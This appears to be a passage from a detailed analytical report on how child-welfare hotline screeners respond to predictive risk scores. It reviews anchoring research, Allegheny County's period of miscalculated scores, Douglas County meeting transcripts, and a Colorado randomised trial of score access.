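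In the loans setting, the score reduced the average estimated risk from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent. Refusals hardly changed, going from 22.1 to 23.1 per cent, although they would have fallen if participants had kept the same standard. People who saw the score refused applicants they would otherwise have considered safe enough. At a perceived risk of 30 per cent, the likelihood of refusal was 8.7 per cent without the score and 18.8 per cent with it. Overall, showing the score multiplied the odds of refusal at a given perceived risk by 2.09.

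In the pretrial setting, the score made detention decisions more sensitive to perceived risk. Each additional 10 percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Defendants with a perceived risk of 30 per cent were less likely to be detained with the score, and those at 60 per cent were more likely to be.

Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who saw a score expressed slightly *less* support for basing decisions on risk.

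This is not anchoring, because the change remains after allowing for any shift in the estimate. A hotline could have both problems. If screeners responded like the loan participants, they would investigate more families at every level of perceived risk. If they responded like the pretrial participants, they would investigate more of the families who seemed risky and fewer of the others. Green and Chen do not know why the two settings differed, so we cannot predict from their experiment which would happen. Their participants were laypeople who read short profiles, and their choices affected no family or applicant. Green and Chen cite evidence that judges and financial professionals share many of the biases of laypeople, but they tested neither group. They displayed risk as a percentage rounded to the nearest ten, without a recommendation, so a ventile or a flag might not have the same effect.

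### From the laboratory to the hotline

In the court experiments, the anchor and the answer were both in months, whereas a screener sees a ventile and makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to investigate. The meta-analysis found weak or absent effects when the anchor and the answer measured different things, and Englich describes an experiment in which suggested heights for the Brandenburg Gate had less effect on estimates of its width. But anchors sometimes affect a different kind of judgment. In simulated injury claims, a larger request for compensation raised both the award and the judged probability that the defendant had caused the injury.

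A displayed ventile would most plausibly affect the decision by changing the screener's own estimate of risk, but many such changes would not alter the decision. If screeners in the earlier example investigated every family they rated 8 or higher, ratings of 9 and 13 would both lead to an investigation. If they investigated only families rated 10 or higher, only the 13 would, so the displayed score would determine the decision. A county could measure the effect on decisions directly. Suppose screeners investigated 45 per cent of a set of reports when shown a 6, and 55 per cent of the same reports when shown a 16. The effect would be one percentage point per ventile. This figure is useful for comparing displays, but it is not an anchoring index because it divides percentage points by ventiles, and an anchoring index divides two quantities in the same units.

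Classic anchoring experiments also make people compare the number with their own view before answering. A screener who glances at a score while typing may not make this comparison, which should weaken anchoring, but one who must justify disagreeing with the score to a supervisor probably will.

Anchoring is hard to tell apart from sensible use mainly because the risk score is informative. Suppose a screener judges from the call alone that a child has a 10 per cent chance of placement if the county investigates, and the tool then shows a score of 20. About 13 per cent of children in screened-in discretionary reports went into care within two years, against about 55 per cent of investigated children who scored 20. In odds, that is roughly 0.15 against 1.2, so a score of 20 multiplies the odds by about eight. The screener's 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9, which become 8 to 9, or a chance of about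 47 per cent.

A careful screener could therefore revise a 10 per cent estimate to nearly 50 per cent without any bias. The calculation is rough and assumes that the call and the score provide separate information. The two often overlap, because Allegheny's screeners already look up some of the records the tool uses. A screener who worried about an earlier case and then raised the estimate by the full amount for a high score would count that case twice, which is a mistake but not anchoring.

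### What a wrong score can reveal

A wrong score makes it easier to tell whether a screener is responding to the number on the screen or to the family's records. If a fault displays a 6 for a family whose assessed score is 16, a decision that fits the 6 is more likely to reflect the display than the records.

This shows that the score influences screeners, but not that it biases them. A screener who does not know that the score is wrong may reasonably believe it, just as a doctor may reasonably act on a laboratory result that later turns out to have been mislabelled. The test for bias is how the screener responds to signs that the score is wrong.

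We can compare the three possible responses using a simple model in which a screener's rating is a weighted average of the shown score and their own reading of the case. In the example with an index of 0.4, the shown score has a weight of 0.4 and the screener's reading has a weight of 0.6. If that reading is 11, the model gives the example's ratings: 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 11 = 9 and 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 11 = 13.

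| | Rating if shown 6 | Rating if shown 16 | If the file plainly contradicts the score | If the screener learns the score was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 6 | 16 | The rating still follows the score | The rating follows the corrected score |
| Anchoring | 9 | 13 | The rating stays closer to the score than the evidence warrants | Some of the shift remains |
| Sensible updating, if the score deserves a weight of 0.4 | 9 | 13 | The rating moves back towards 11 | The rating returns to 11, then moves by a suitable amount towards the corrected score |

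Anchoring and sensible updating predict the same ratings until the screener has a reason to doubt the score. Records of decisions made with wrong scores, such as those from Allegheny, can show whether screeners followed the displayed score completely, partly or not at all. To tell whether they were anchored, a researcher would also have to know what each screener could see in the file. If the score influences screeners as much when the file obviously contradicts it as when it doesn't, sensible updating is hard to defend as the explanation.

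Averages can also hide differences between screeners. If 40 per cent of screeners deferred to a score of 6 and the rest ignored it and gave a rating of 11, the average would be 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 11 = 9, the same as if everyone had moved part of the way from 11 to 6. Individual ratings would show the difference, since they would cluster at 6 and 11 instead of around 9. Yes-or-no decisions would not show it unless the same screener handled many wrong scores.

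With an index of 0.4, a score that is wrong by two ventiles moves the rating by less than one point, which would change few decisions. A larger error moves the rating further but is easier for a screener to notice. In the first version of Allegheny's tool, a wrong score that crossed the threshold for the mandatory flag would also have changed who had to approve a screen-out, so a change in the decision might have been due to the approval procedure rather than to anchoring.

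An experiment could separate anchoring from sensible updating more cleanly. One group of screeners would rate a practice case with a score beside it, learn that the score belonged to another family, and rate the case again. Another group would rate the case without seeing a score. If the first group's new ratings were still closer to the score than the other group's ratings, the difference would be anchoring, because nobody has a good reason to use another family's score.

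## What did Allegheny's screeners do when the tool showed wrong scores?

For at least the first seventeen months after the Allegheny tool's launch in August 2016, the score screeners saw often differed from the one the model should have produced. The county later found the fault and disclosed it, so researchers could compare the score each screener saw with the correct one and look at the decision that followed. De-Arteaga and colleagues published a first analysis in 2020, and the same three researchers analyzed the records again in 2022 with a regression model. Both papers cover decisions up to December 2017. Deliberately giving screeners false scores about real children would be unethical, so this accident is the best available evidence on whether they follow the score they see.

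### Zeros in place of records

When a screener ran the tool, it looked up the family's records in the county's databases. Some of these live queries wrongly returned a zero for a count or a yes-or-no item, and the model used those zeros to calculate the score.

If the hungry boy's family had been reported three times before but the query had returned 0, the model would have scored the family as new to the hotline and might have produced a 12 instead of the correct 17. The three reports would still have been in the case system, where screeners looked up every family anyway.

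To find the errors, De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated each score afterwards and compared this assessed score with the shown score. The two could also differ because records change as a case develops, and the person named as the perpetrator on the day of the call may not be the one named later. The researchers expected such changes to affect the score less than the zeros did.

The 2020 paper describes the shown scores as mostly equal or very close to the assessed ones. The fault looks more widespread in the reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which covers 10,946 reports. The shown score was correct for only 22 per cent of them, too low for 53 per cent and too high for 24 per cent. Most of the errors were small, however. In a passage about reports that should have carried the mandatory flag, the researchers say the error exceeded 5 points in 10 per cent of cases.

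Small errors could still remove the flag, which depended on a placement score of 18 or more.

| Number on the screen | Flag correctly shown | Flag wrongly missing | Flag wrongly shown | Flag correctly absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 333 | 1,682 | 1 | 3,820 |
| Right | 498 | 223 | 7 | 1,730 |
| Too high | 60 | 53 | 33 | 2,506 |
| All reports | 891 | 1,958 | 41 | 8,056 |

Of the 2,849 reports that should have had a flag, 1,958 (69 per cent) did not. The county had designed the display to flag about a quarter of reports, but screeners saw a flag on fewer than one in ten. Only 41 reports had a flag they should not have had.

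In 223 reports, the screen showed the right number but was missing the flag, because the flag depended on the placement score alone. If a child's repeat-report score was 19 and the fault cut the placement score from 18 to 14, the screen showed a correct 19 without the flag.

### What changed after launch

Wrong scores could mislead screeners only if the screeners considered scores when making decisions, so De-Arteaga and colleagues first checked whether the tool had changed any decisions.

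In the 2020 paper, staff screened in about 45 per cent of reports both before and after launch, probably because the county had a limited number of investigators. But the screen-in rate rose from 58 to 71 per cent among reports that met the flag's threshold, with a sharp jump in the month of launch, and fell among reports with low and moderate scores.

The reanalysis found the same pattern, but with different rates. Staff screened in 63 per cent of reports before launch and 57 per cent after. The rate rose from 65 to 77 per cent for reports that met the threshold and fell from 61 to 49 per cent for the rest. The researchers also compared 2015 with the first seven months of 2016, when no screener had a score, and found similar rates in both periods, so a gradual trend is an unlikely explanation.

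Each figure below is comparable only with others from the same paper, because the two papers count different things. The first describes its sample as 27,575 records of individual children on 11,802 reports. The second counts whole reports, 12,680 from before launch and 10,946 from after it, and its overall screen-in rate is more than ten points higher. The county gives another baseline on a web page about the tool, reporting that staff used to screen out 27 per cent of the highest-risk cases and screen in 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones.

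Most of the highest-scoring reports had no flag on the screen, and the reanalysis found that staff screened in about the same share of them whether or not the flag appeared. The flag may therefore not explain the rise among these reports, although the 2020 paper leans towards that explanation because screening out a flagged report took a supervisor's approval. The researchers who did the reanalysis called their finding surprising. They suggested that screeners still had some warning because most of the reports showed fairly high scores. They also suggested that the tool may have changed what screeners thought important, as the scores in Green and Chen's experiment seem to have done, and led them to pay more attention to a family's history in the records. In that case, the tool could have influenced a decision even when the score on the screen was wrong.

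Screeners also differed in how much the tool changed their decisions. The reanalysis gives separate results for seven screeners who each handled at least 500 reports both before and after launch. Three had already made decisions that closely tracked the assessed score before they could see any score, and the tool did little to strengthen that link. The other four made decisions that tracked the score more closely after launch. One of the first three had rarely screened in reports above the flag's threshold before launch, and changed more than the others on those reports.

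### Reports with the same shown score

The 2020 paper compared reports that looked alike on the screen. If screeners simply deferred to the score, they would treat all reports displayed with a score of 13 the same way, whether the correct score was 9, 13 or 17.

Overall, screeners' decisions followed the score they should have seen (the assessed score) more closely than the one the tool showed them. Among reports with a shown score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose shown score was too low, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. They screened in around 30 per cent of the reports with the lowest shown scores, but only a very small fraction of those with the lowest assessed scores.

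Investigators' findings fitted this pattern. When staff screened in an underestimated report from the 11 to 15 group, investigators accepted the family for services more than half the time, compared with 15 per cent for the other reports in the group. As far as is known, investigators could not see the score, so it is unlikely to have influenced them directly.

Screeners were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they screened in reports with overestimated scores about as often as reports correctly given the same score. A family that should have had a 9 but was given a 13 was about as likely to be investigated as a family with a correct 13, as we would expect if screeners deferred to the tool. But many of the errors were small, so the two families in a typical comparison may have been nearly alike in risk.

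At the top of the scale, staff did seem to discount false alarms. They screened in 66 per cent of all flagged reports but 57 per cent of those that should not have been flagged. De-Arteaga and colleagues took the lower rate as a sign that screeners were more willing to override a wrong flag. Staff screened out about a third of all flagged reports, although the county states on its web page that a call at this level "must be investigated".

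The evidence for this is thin because wrong flags were rare. The counts in the reanalysis imply that the 57 per cent comes from about 41 reports, which would give a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. The true rate could easily have been 66 per cent or higher.

The 2020 paper also examined reports that should have carried a flag. It found that staff screened in about the same share of them whatever the shown score, even when the placement score calculated on the day was more than 12 points too low. This doesn't necessarily mean that staff corrected for the errors, because a family whose placement score was far too low could still have had a high number on the thermometer from its repeat-report score.

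### Reports with the same assessed score

The 2022 reanalysis turned the comparison around and compared reports that deserved the same score but did not all receive it. Its model estimates how the odds of screening in a report depended on

- the assessed score, and whether the report should have had a flag
- whether the call came before or after launch
- whether the shown score was too low or too high
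- whether a flag was wrongly shown or wrongly missing.

The analysis also adjusts for the month, the individual screener and the types of allegation. Allegation type matters because a call about a child with no caregiver is more likely than most to lead to an investigation, whatever the score. The data cover 23,626 reports from before and after the tool's launch.

A second model covers only the reports that staff screened in and estimates the odds that the investigation was warranted. The researchers counted an investigation as warranted if the county accepted the family for services or reopened a case.

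The table converts the papers' coefficients into odds ratios. Each ratio compares reports displayed with a wrong score to reports with the same assessed score and a correct display. A ratio of 1 means that the error made no difference, and a ratio of 1.7 would raise a 50 per cent chance of investigation to 63 per cent. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Error on the screen | Odds of screening in | Odds that the investigation was warranted |
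|---|---|---|
| Score too low | 1.70 (1.52 to 1.90) | 2.76 (2.34 to 3.26) |
| Score too high | 1.19 (1.07 to 1.32) | 1.23 (0.97 to 1.55) |
| Flag wrongly shown | 2.06 (0.98 to 4.32) | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.72) |
| Flag wrongly missing | 0.80 (0.69 to 0.93) | 1.13 (0.92 to 1.40) |

The first odds ratio in the table is well above 1 (the coefficient is 0.530). If screeners had deferred to the displayed score, it would be below 1, because low scores would have led them to close reports they should have investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that screeners avoided omission errors and that the investigations they ordered despite a low score were justified.

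If screeners deferred to scores that were too high, the odds ratio for investigation would be above 1. The estimate is slightly above 1 (the coefficient is 0.174), which would raise a 50 per cent chance of investigation to 54 per cent. The researchers saw little evidence of automation bias, because investigators found these families at least as likely to need services as correctly scored ones. However, the effect was largest when the assessed score was low, which is where one would expect a wrongly high score to cause unnecessary investigations. In an alternative model that used the size of the error, the chance of screening in rose with the overestimate, but the chance that the investigation was warranted stayed about the same.

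The results for wrongly shown flags are less reassuring. A wrongly shown flag roughly doubled the odds that a report was screened in (coefficient 0.721), though the interval around this estimate includes zero because there were only 41 such reports. Most of these reports also had a score that was too high. Combining the two errors gives an odds ratio of about 2.4, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of investigation to 71 per cent.

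In the outcome model, when staff investigated a family with a wrong flag, the odds that the investigation was warranted were about a quarter of those for a comparable family without one. If screeners had ordered these investigations because of something worrying in the call, investigators should have found a need for services about as often as in other investigations. Commission errors would produce this combination of more investigations and a smaller share that proved warranted.

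De-Arteaga and colleagues describe this only as a hint of automation bias. Neither wrong-flag result meets the 1 per cent significance threshold they had set. The outcome result would meet the more common 5 per cent threshold, but it is based on fewer than 41 investigations, so a handful of families could have produced it.

The 2020 paper presents wrong flags as errors that screeners tended to catch, while the reanalysis presents them as errors that may have misled screeners. Both could be true, because staff may have screened in wrongly flagged reports less often than correctly flagged ones, yet more often than they would have without the flag. Only the second comparison measures the effect of the flag, because it is between families of similar risk, whereas the correctly flagged families in the first were riskier.

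The last row of the table compares reports that should have had a flag, with and without one, adjusting separately for whether the score was too low or too high. Without the flag, the odds of screening in were 20 per cent lower. The researchers stress that most of the reports missing a flag also had scores that were too low, and that the net effect of both errors was still an odds ratio of about 1.36. The net effect is a reasonable account of what happened to those children, but the flag's separate contribution is more relevant to the effect of the display. In both flag results, staff screened in more reports when a flag was present.

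### Can the decisions bear this reading?

The researchers' main argument is that screeners who corrected wrong scores must have been using other information. This is a good argument against complete deference to the score, but a much weaker one against anchoring, which would pull a decision only part of the way towards the score.

The first difficulty is that the errors were not random. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained two models to predict the size of the error from the characteristics of a report, and both did substantially better than chance. A plausible explanation is that a query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing if the true value is zero, so the fault could distort the score of a family with a long history more than that of a family with none. Underestimated reports may therefore have been riskier than other reports with the same assessed score, in ways that a screener reading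 the file would notice.

This would explain why the odds ratio for underestimated reports is above 1. Screeners who ignored the display and judged perfectly by the assessed score would have produced a ratio of 1. Something else about these reports made staff more likely to investigate them, and it could be masking an effect of the low score. Suppose the extra risk multiplied the odds of an investigation by 2.2 and the falsely low score multiplied them by 0.77. The result would be the observed 1.7, even though the low score had deterred some investigations. The data cannot separate these two effects, and neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault to find out which earlier reports it would have affected.

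The researchers acknowledge the problem and try to address it with the outcome model, which does confirm that underestimated reports were riskier. But the model includes only families whom staff chose to investigate, and that choice could affect the result. If low scores reassured screeners, they might have sent investigators only to the most alarming underestimated reports, and investigators would then have found a high share of families in need of services. The researchers interpret a low share among wrongly flagged families as a sign that staff investigated too readily. By the same logic, the high share among underestimated families could mean that staff did not investigate readily enough. It could also mean only that this group contained more very serious cases.

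Both outcome analyses leave out the children most relevant to omission errors, those whose underestimated reports were screened out. In the 2020 paper, staff screened out about 40 per cent of underestimated reports with a shown score of 11 to 15. The claim that screeners avoided omission errors therefore means that they avoided many, and nobody knows how many they made.

Another weakness of the outcome measure is that it includes the reopening of closed cases, which is possible only for families with a previous case. Families with long histories would score higher on this measure even if their present circumstances were no worse than anyone else's.

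The recalculated scores might also contain information from after the decision. An investigation could easily lead staff to correct the records of who lives with a child or who was responsible for harm. If such a correction raised the assessed score, the report would count as underestimated *because* staff had screened it in. Even minor changes could have moved some reports into the "too low" group, since a difference of a single ventile was enough. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that later changes to the records mattered little, which is probably true for large errors.

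Small errors also weaken the evidence, because an error of one or two points would rarely change a decision even if the displayed score had considerable influence. Most of the 8,488 wrong scores therefore provide little evidence of what screeners would have done with a badly wrong one. The alternative model in the reanalysis is better suited to this question because it accounts for the size of the error. In that model, the chance of screening in rises as the underestimate grows to about 5 points, then levels off. The model still cannot rule out a hidden influence, for the reasons already given.

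The records also don't show whether the screener or the supervisor caught a given error. A county would need to know this to decide whether its screeners can work without close supervision.

The tool showed scores in the same format throughout, so the episode can't be used to compare a number with a percentage or a colour. The closest it offers to a comparison of displays is the flag, which the fault removed from some reports but not others. Those reports also lost the requirement for a supervisor's approval, so the effect of seeing the flag can't be separated from the effect of that requirement.

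### What full deference would have done

In the reanalysis, the researchers calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the same share of reports but chosen them by the shown score alone. It would have screened in 66 per cent of reports involving a black child and 51 per cent of the others. Staff actually screened in 62 and 53 per cent, so their departures from the score reduced the gap from 15 percentage points to 9. The gap had also been 9 points before the tool's launch, when the rates were 68 and 59 per cent.

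The results for poverty were similar. For children in neighbourhoods where at least a fifth of households were poor, the score alone would have produced a screen-in rate of 65 per cent, against 54 per cent for other children. The actual rates were 58 and 57 per cent.

These figures confirm that staff did not treat the score as an instruction. They do not show that staff were good at spotting errors, because the model showed no clear difference between groups in how screeners responded to the score. The gaps narrowed because screeners considered other factors on all kinds of reports, whether the score was right or wrong.

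### Why the screeners may have caught the errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed the results with county staff and suggested some features of the hotline that might explain them. They could not test these explanations because none of the features varied during the study.

Screeners still had the caller's account and full access to the case system. The fault corrupted the model's inputs but not the databases, so a screener who looked up a family would find the history that the model had missed. If this is the main reason, the result may not hold at hotlines where the score replaces the search or staff have no time to search.

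Many screeners had learned the job without a score, by reading raw records and forming a view from them. People hired after the launch might not compensate for wrong scores as well, so *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examines whether screeners' experience was associated with their ability to do so. The question matters more each year, as a growing share of the staff will never have worked without the tool.

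The tool displayed a score but none of the facts behind it. The researchers thought this could have helped or hindered screeners. If the screen had listed "previous reports: 0" for a family with three previous reports, somebody might have found the fault within days. But screeners might also have trusted the list and skipped the search that allowed them to correct the score.

Another possible reason is that screeners had cause to doubt the tool. While the fault was active, most of those in Hornby Zeller Associates' survey said, correctly, that scores occasionally seemed inaccurate. Screeners who see a tool miss a family's history learn to check its scores, so they might have corrected fewer errors if the same faults had appeared in a tool with a good record. The Allegheny evidence could therefore understate how much a trusted score influences screeners.

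The only close precedent that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite is another reason not to generalise. In a study of mistaken sentencing recommendations in Maryland, judges tended to follow recommendations that were wrongly lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were wrongly harsh. Allegheny's screeners did roughly the reverse, resisting wrongly low scores more than wrongly high ones. One possible reason is that screeners fear missing a child in danger more than they fear an unnecessary investigation.

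### Other periods of wrong scores

A separate fault made the tool display newborns' scores as 0 for about the first four months after launch, until the county corrected it at the end of November 2016. The scale starts at 1, so a screener could have taken the 0 to mean either that no score was available or that the risk was lower than the lowest possible score. The county's rule requiring a field screen when allegations affect a child of three or under would have limited the harm from misreading a 0. The reanalysis covers only reports with an estimated score, and neither paper examines how screeners responded to the zeros.

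The main fault probably lasted longer than the period the researchers studied. The Associated Press, in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), reported that the county had confirmed a technical glitch that sometimes produced scores that were too low or too high for "more than two years". The county said it had since fixed the problem. The article gives no start or end date. If the fault began at launch, it continued until at least August 2018, eight months after the last decision in either paper, and may have lasted almost until the county retired the first version of the tool that November. The county published a reply on 9 May 2022. Its web page calls several of the article's points inaccurate but does not list them, so the two-year figure relies on the news agency's account.

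The Associated Press also described a study of racial disparities by a team at Carnegie Mellon University. It covered August 2016 to May 2018, ending five months after the period covered by the two papers. The team found that staff disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. It compared staff decisions with what the tool would have done alone, which doesn't show whether staff treated wrong scores differently from right ones. There appears to be no published analysis of how screeners handled the wrong scores of 2018.

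No later fault has come to light in the second or third version of the tool. Ho and Burke (2023), in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination*, reported the county's statement that it had updated the algorithm several times. Neither their article nor the county's current web page mentions further errors. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the first fault went unnoticed for some time although it altered most of the scores on the screen, and a screener who sees a 12 cannot tell from the display that it should have been a 17.

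## How do screeners use a number from 1 to 20?

The Allegheny records show what staff decided while the tool displayed wrong scores, but not the conversations behind those decisions. In Douglas County, teams discussed reports in screening meetings, and Eiermann and colleagues transcribed videos of 41 of these meetings, covering 207 reports, from soon after the county introduced its tool. The meetings were part of a randomised trial in which some teams could see the score and others could not.

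Each team reviewed the family's records and the caller's report, discussed the case and made a provisional decision. Only then did teams with access to the score open it. A report took about 12 minutes on average, including less than 3 minutes of discussion before the score. Staff knew that researchers would study the recordings, so they may have justified their decisions more fully than usual.

### Extreme scores, middle scores and surprises

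Eiermann and colleagues saw nobody question a score that agreed with the team's decision. If a team had decided to screen out a report and then saw a low score, somebody would remark that this made sense, and the team would move on. Teams that had decided to investigate treated a high score the same way. This habit could do harm that the decision records wouldn't show. If a team and the tool had both overlooked something, a low score would make the team more confident in its mistake.

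Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated staff because they had to decide whether to investigate, and these scores did not help them choose. One team could not decide whether the evidence justified an investigation, opened the tool, saw an 8 and learned nothing from it. A member of another team called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a third caseworker described middle scores as "useless".

They had a point, because the predicted risk changes little across the middle of the scale. But the chart put the chance of placement for a score of 8 below 5 per cent, so an undecided team could have taken an 8 as mild reassurance about the family's history. The teams seem to have read the middle of the dial as "don't know", with safety at one end and danger at the other.

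Eiermann and colleagues suggest that the teams never discussed the chart's percentages because the score was more prominent on the screen, or because the percentages varied too little across the middle scores to seem meaningful. Several remarks they quote from the transcripts show that staff set middle scores aside, but the researchers do not count how many such scores the teams saw, so it is unclear how consistently staff did this.

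Staff engaged most with scores that surprised them. Sometimes they guessed the score before looking. In one meeting a caseworker guessed 8, but the score was 15. After a short exchange about the family's history, which did not seem too bad, the caseworker stuck with 8. The caseworker's weight of advice, the measure used earlier for the pathologists, was therefore zero.

More often, staff argued that the tool was wrong because it relied too much on the past, gave too much weight to particular facts, or did not account for the family's circumstances. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the concerns behind the score were old and the agency had already investigated them. Another team screened out a report with the same score after a caseworker pointed out that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school. In four cases, staff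 justified screening out a report by noting that the family already had a social worker or a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. State rules allowed staff to deal with a new concern within an assessment that was already open.

Many of these explanations were reasonable, since the tool did ignore the current report. In other cases, staff misunderstood what went into the score. One caseworker thought a score was low because the family's history contained only a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. In another case, staff attributed a high score to the drinking alleged in the new report, which could have affected the score only if earlier records also mentioned it. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

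Staff looked for flaws in the tool only when its score differed from their own judgment. This did not necessarily lead to worse decisions, but it meant they rarely re-examined a case because of a surprising score. The study did not follow the children, so it cannot show whether the staff were right.

### Two changed decisions

Eiermann and colleagues found two decisions that changed after a team saw a high score. In the first, the team had decided to screen out a report alleging physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker asked colleagues to reconsider the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out abuse. In the second, the team had screened out a report alleging sexual abuse because the child already had another open report. After seeing a 20, a caseworker said that somebody needed to talk to the family,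 and the team proposed combining the two reports into one investigation.

In both cases the high score seems to have made the team less willing to accept uncertainty it already knew about, though neither team learned a new fact about the family. Green and Chen's loan participants similarly applied a stricter standard once they saw a score, but these two cases can only illustrate such an effect.

To check for smaller influences, the researchers ran a logistic regression of the decision to investigate on the score. They found no significant association (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04). They took this to confirm that scores did not lead staff to reconsider, apart from isolated instances.

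The paper does not state how many of the 207 reports came with a score. Only some teams had access, and the tool produced no score in time for reports that arrived after 5 pm. The standard error gives a rough idea of the number. In a logistic regression with one predictor, it is about

1 / √(N × p(1 − p) × s²),

where N is the number of reports, p is the share that teams screened in and s is the standard deviation of the scores. If teams screened in around 40 per cent of reports and s was between 5 and 6 points, a standard error of 0.04 implies that N was roughly 70 to 100. With all 207 reports, the standard error would have been below 0.03. The two changed decisions were therefore probably 2 or 3 per cent of those in which staff saw a score.

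The sample is small, so the margin of error is wide. The 95 per cent interval for the coefficient is −0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.04, or about −0.10 to 0.06 per point on the scale. Within that interval, the odds of an investigation could fall to 0.37 times their starting value over ten points or rise to 1.79 times. If teams investigated 40 per cent of reports scoring 5, they could investigate anywhere from 20 to 54 per cent of those scoring 15.

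That range includes effects large enough to matter, such as the one in the earlier example, where ten points on the display raised investigations by ten percentage points (a coefficient of 0.04). The regression does rule out anything close to full deference, which would have made investigations rise steeply with the score.

The regression also does not measure the effect of seeing the score. Scores summarise family history, which staff read anyway, so decisions might be correlated with the score even if nobody saw it. To isolate the effect of the display, a researcher would have to compare the slope for reports where staff could see the score with the slope for reports where they could not.

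The wider Douglas trial made a comparison of this kind, reported in *Algorithms and Decision-Making* by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), who all worked on the transcripts too. According to Eiermann and colleagues, access to the score made teams slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and had no matching effect on low-risk ones. They suggest that staff worry more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation. Both reversals in the recordings were also toward investigating.

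The trial provided little evidence about whether children were better off. It randomised by team and day, so a family reported twice might have a visible score the first time and none the second. The pandemic also disrupted the trial.

### A trial in which access seems to have helped

A larger trial in another Colorado county followed what happened to the children. *Better Together*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, covers 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. The researchers randomised households, and a child stayed in the same group if somebody reported the family again. The tool displayed scores for families in the access group but not for control families.

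The screen listed a score for every child on the report and displayed the highest most prominently. A chart showed the placement rate at each score, from under 0.5 per cent at 1 to 14 per cent at 15 and 48 per cent at 20. As in Douglas County, staff seem to have discussed only the score. The supervisor usually opened the tool after the team had heard the caller's account and before the team deliberated.

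Using the tool was optional, but teams recorded a score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where one was available, and some probably looked at scores without recording them. Teams recorded low, middle and high scores at about the same rate, so teams here did not skip the middle of the scale, although recording a score does not prove that they used it.

Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. They chose six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment and combined them into an index of harm. The table gives the index and four of its components, counted per child from 30 days after randomisation.

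| Outcome | Average without access | Effect of access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions for injury | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −0.069 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Visits linked to substance exposure | 0.079 | −0.034 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Visits with a maltreatment code | 0.012 | −0.002 (−16%) | 0.585 |
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.050 | 0.046 |

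All the estimates suggest less harm, but they are not independent evidence because one visit can count under several headings. The 21 per cent fall in injury admissions is the most striking result, but it is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of 2 per cent. The index only just crosses the usual threshold for significance, and the researchers had not specified before the trial how they would combine the six kinds of visit. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.10. Access had no detectable effect on placements or on how often callers reported a child again.

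Teams with access to the score did not investigate more families overall, or more of the high-scoring children. The two groups were almost equally likely to investigate at every score. This may be because the caller's allegations and the response required by state law often determine the decision, and because the agency may have just visited a high-scoring child. Among children who scored 20, 30 per cent had been the subject of an investigation in the previous year.

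### How could a score help if nobody followed it?

The researchers' main test compares later harm among screened-out children in the two groups. Random assignment made the groups alike at the outset, and screened-out families were not investigated in either. If screened-out children in the access group later came to less harm, their teams must have been better at identifying families they could safely leave alone. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower with access than without it (p-value of about 0.07).

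Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the investigated children in the access group and 6 per cent in the control group, which supports the same conclusion. Investigators did not normally see the score, so the most likely reason for the difference is that teams had sent them to different children.

The clearest difference at any one score was at 20. Among children with that score whom teams screened out, those in the control group later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average, compared with about 0.1 when teams could see the score. Teams that saw the score investigated children with a 20 about as often as the control group did, but seem to have chosen better which ones to investigate. The p-value was again 0.07.

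Grimon and Mills think the score left staff freer to consider the new allegation in light of the family's history, because it condensed a long record that they would otherwise have had to piece together. A high score might lead a team to ask what had changed since the last investigation, and the team could still screen the report out if nothing had.

They tested this on the notes that teams wrote during meetings. When teams had access, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings, other children or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Each is a rise of about 7 per cent. The benefits of access also appeared almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Help with the history should be most useful in these cases.

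This evidence is suggestive at best. A statistical model that used the topics in the notes to predict whether a team had access did only slightly better than guessing. Some of the change in wording may also have come from recording the scores. A note-taker with three scores to write down has a reason to mention the older child and the younger one, and a team that notes a high score has a reason to add that it reflects prior reports.

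If the account is right, listing a score for each child may have mattered. Allegheny's tool shows one score for the whole report. The researchers expected that a list might draw attention to every child in the household, and the notes fit that expectation. But the study had no comparison group that saw a single score, so the effect of the list remains a guess.

The trial also doesn't show whether the value of the score mattered. Seeing any score might have reminded staff to think about family history, and Grimon and Mills say they cannot rule this out. For 11 per cent of the children in the access group, staff tried to open the score but the system failed to supply it, and those children fared much like the control group. This suggests that the trial's routine alone was not responsible, but a reminder could still have come from seeing any number.

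Decisions about black children suggest that the score's value did matter. In the control group, teams investigated black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores. In the access group, the difference nearly disappeared. A low score may have led staff to question an unconscious assumption. However, the sample included only 170 black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

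### Scores in the morning, none in the afternoon

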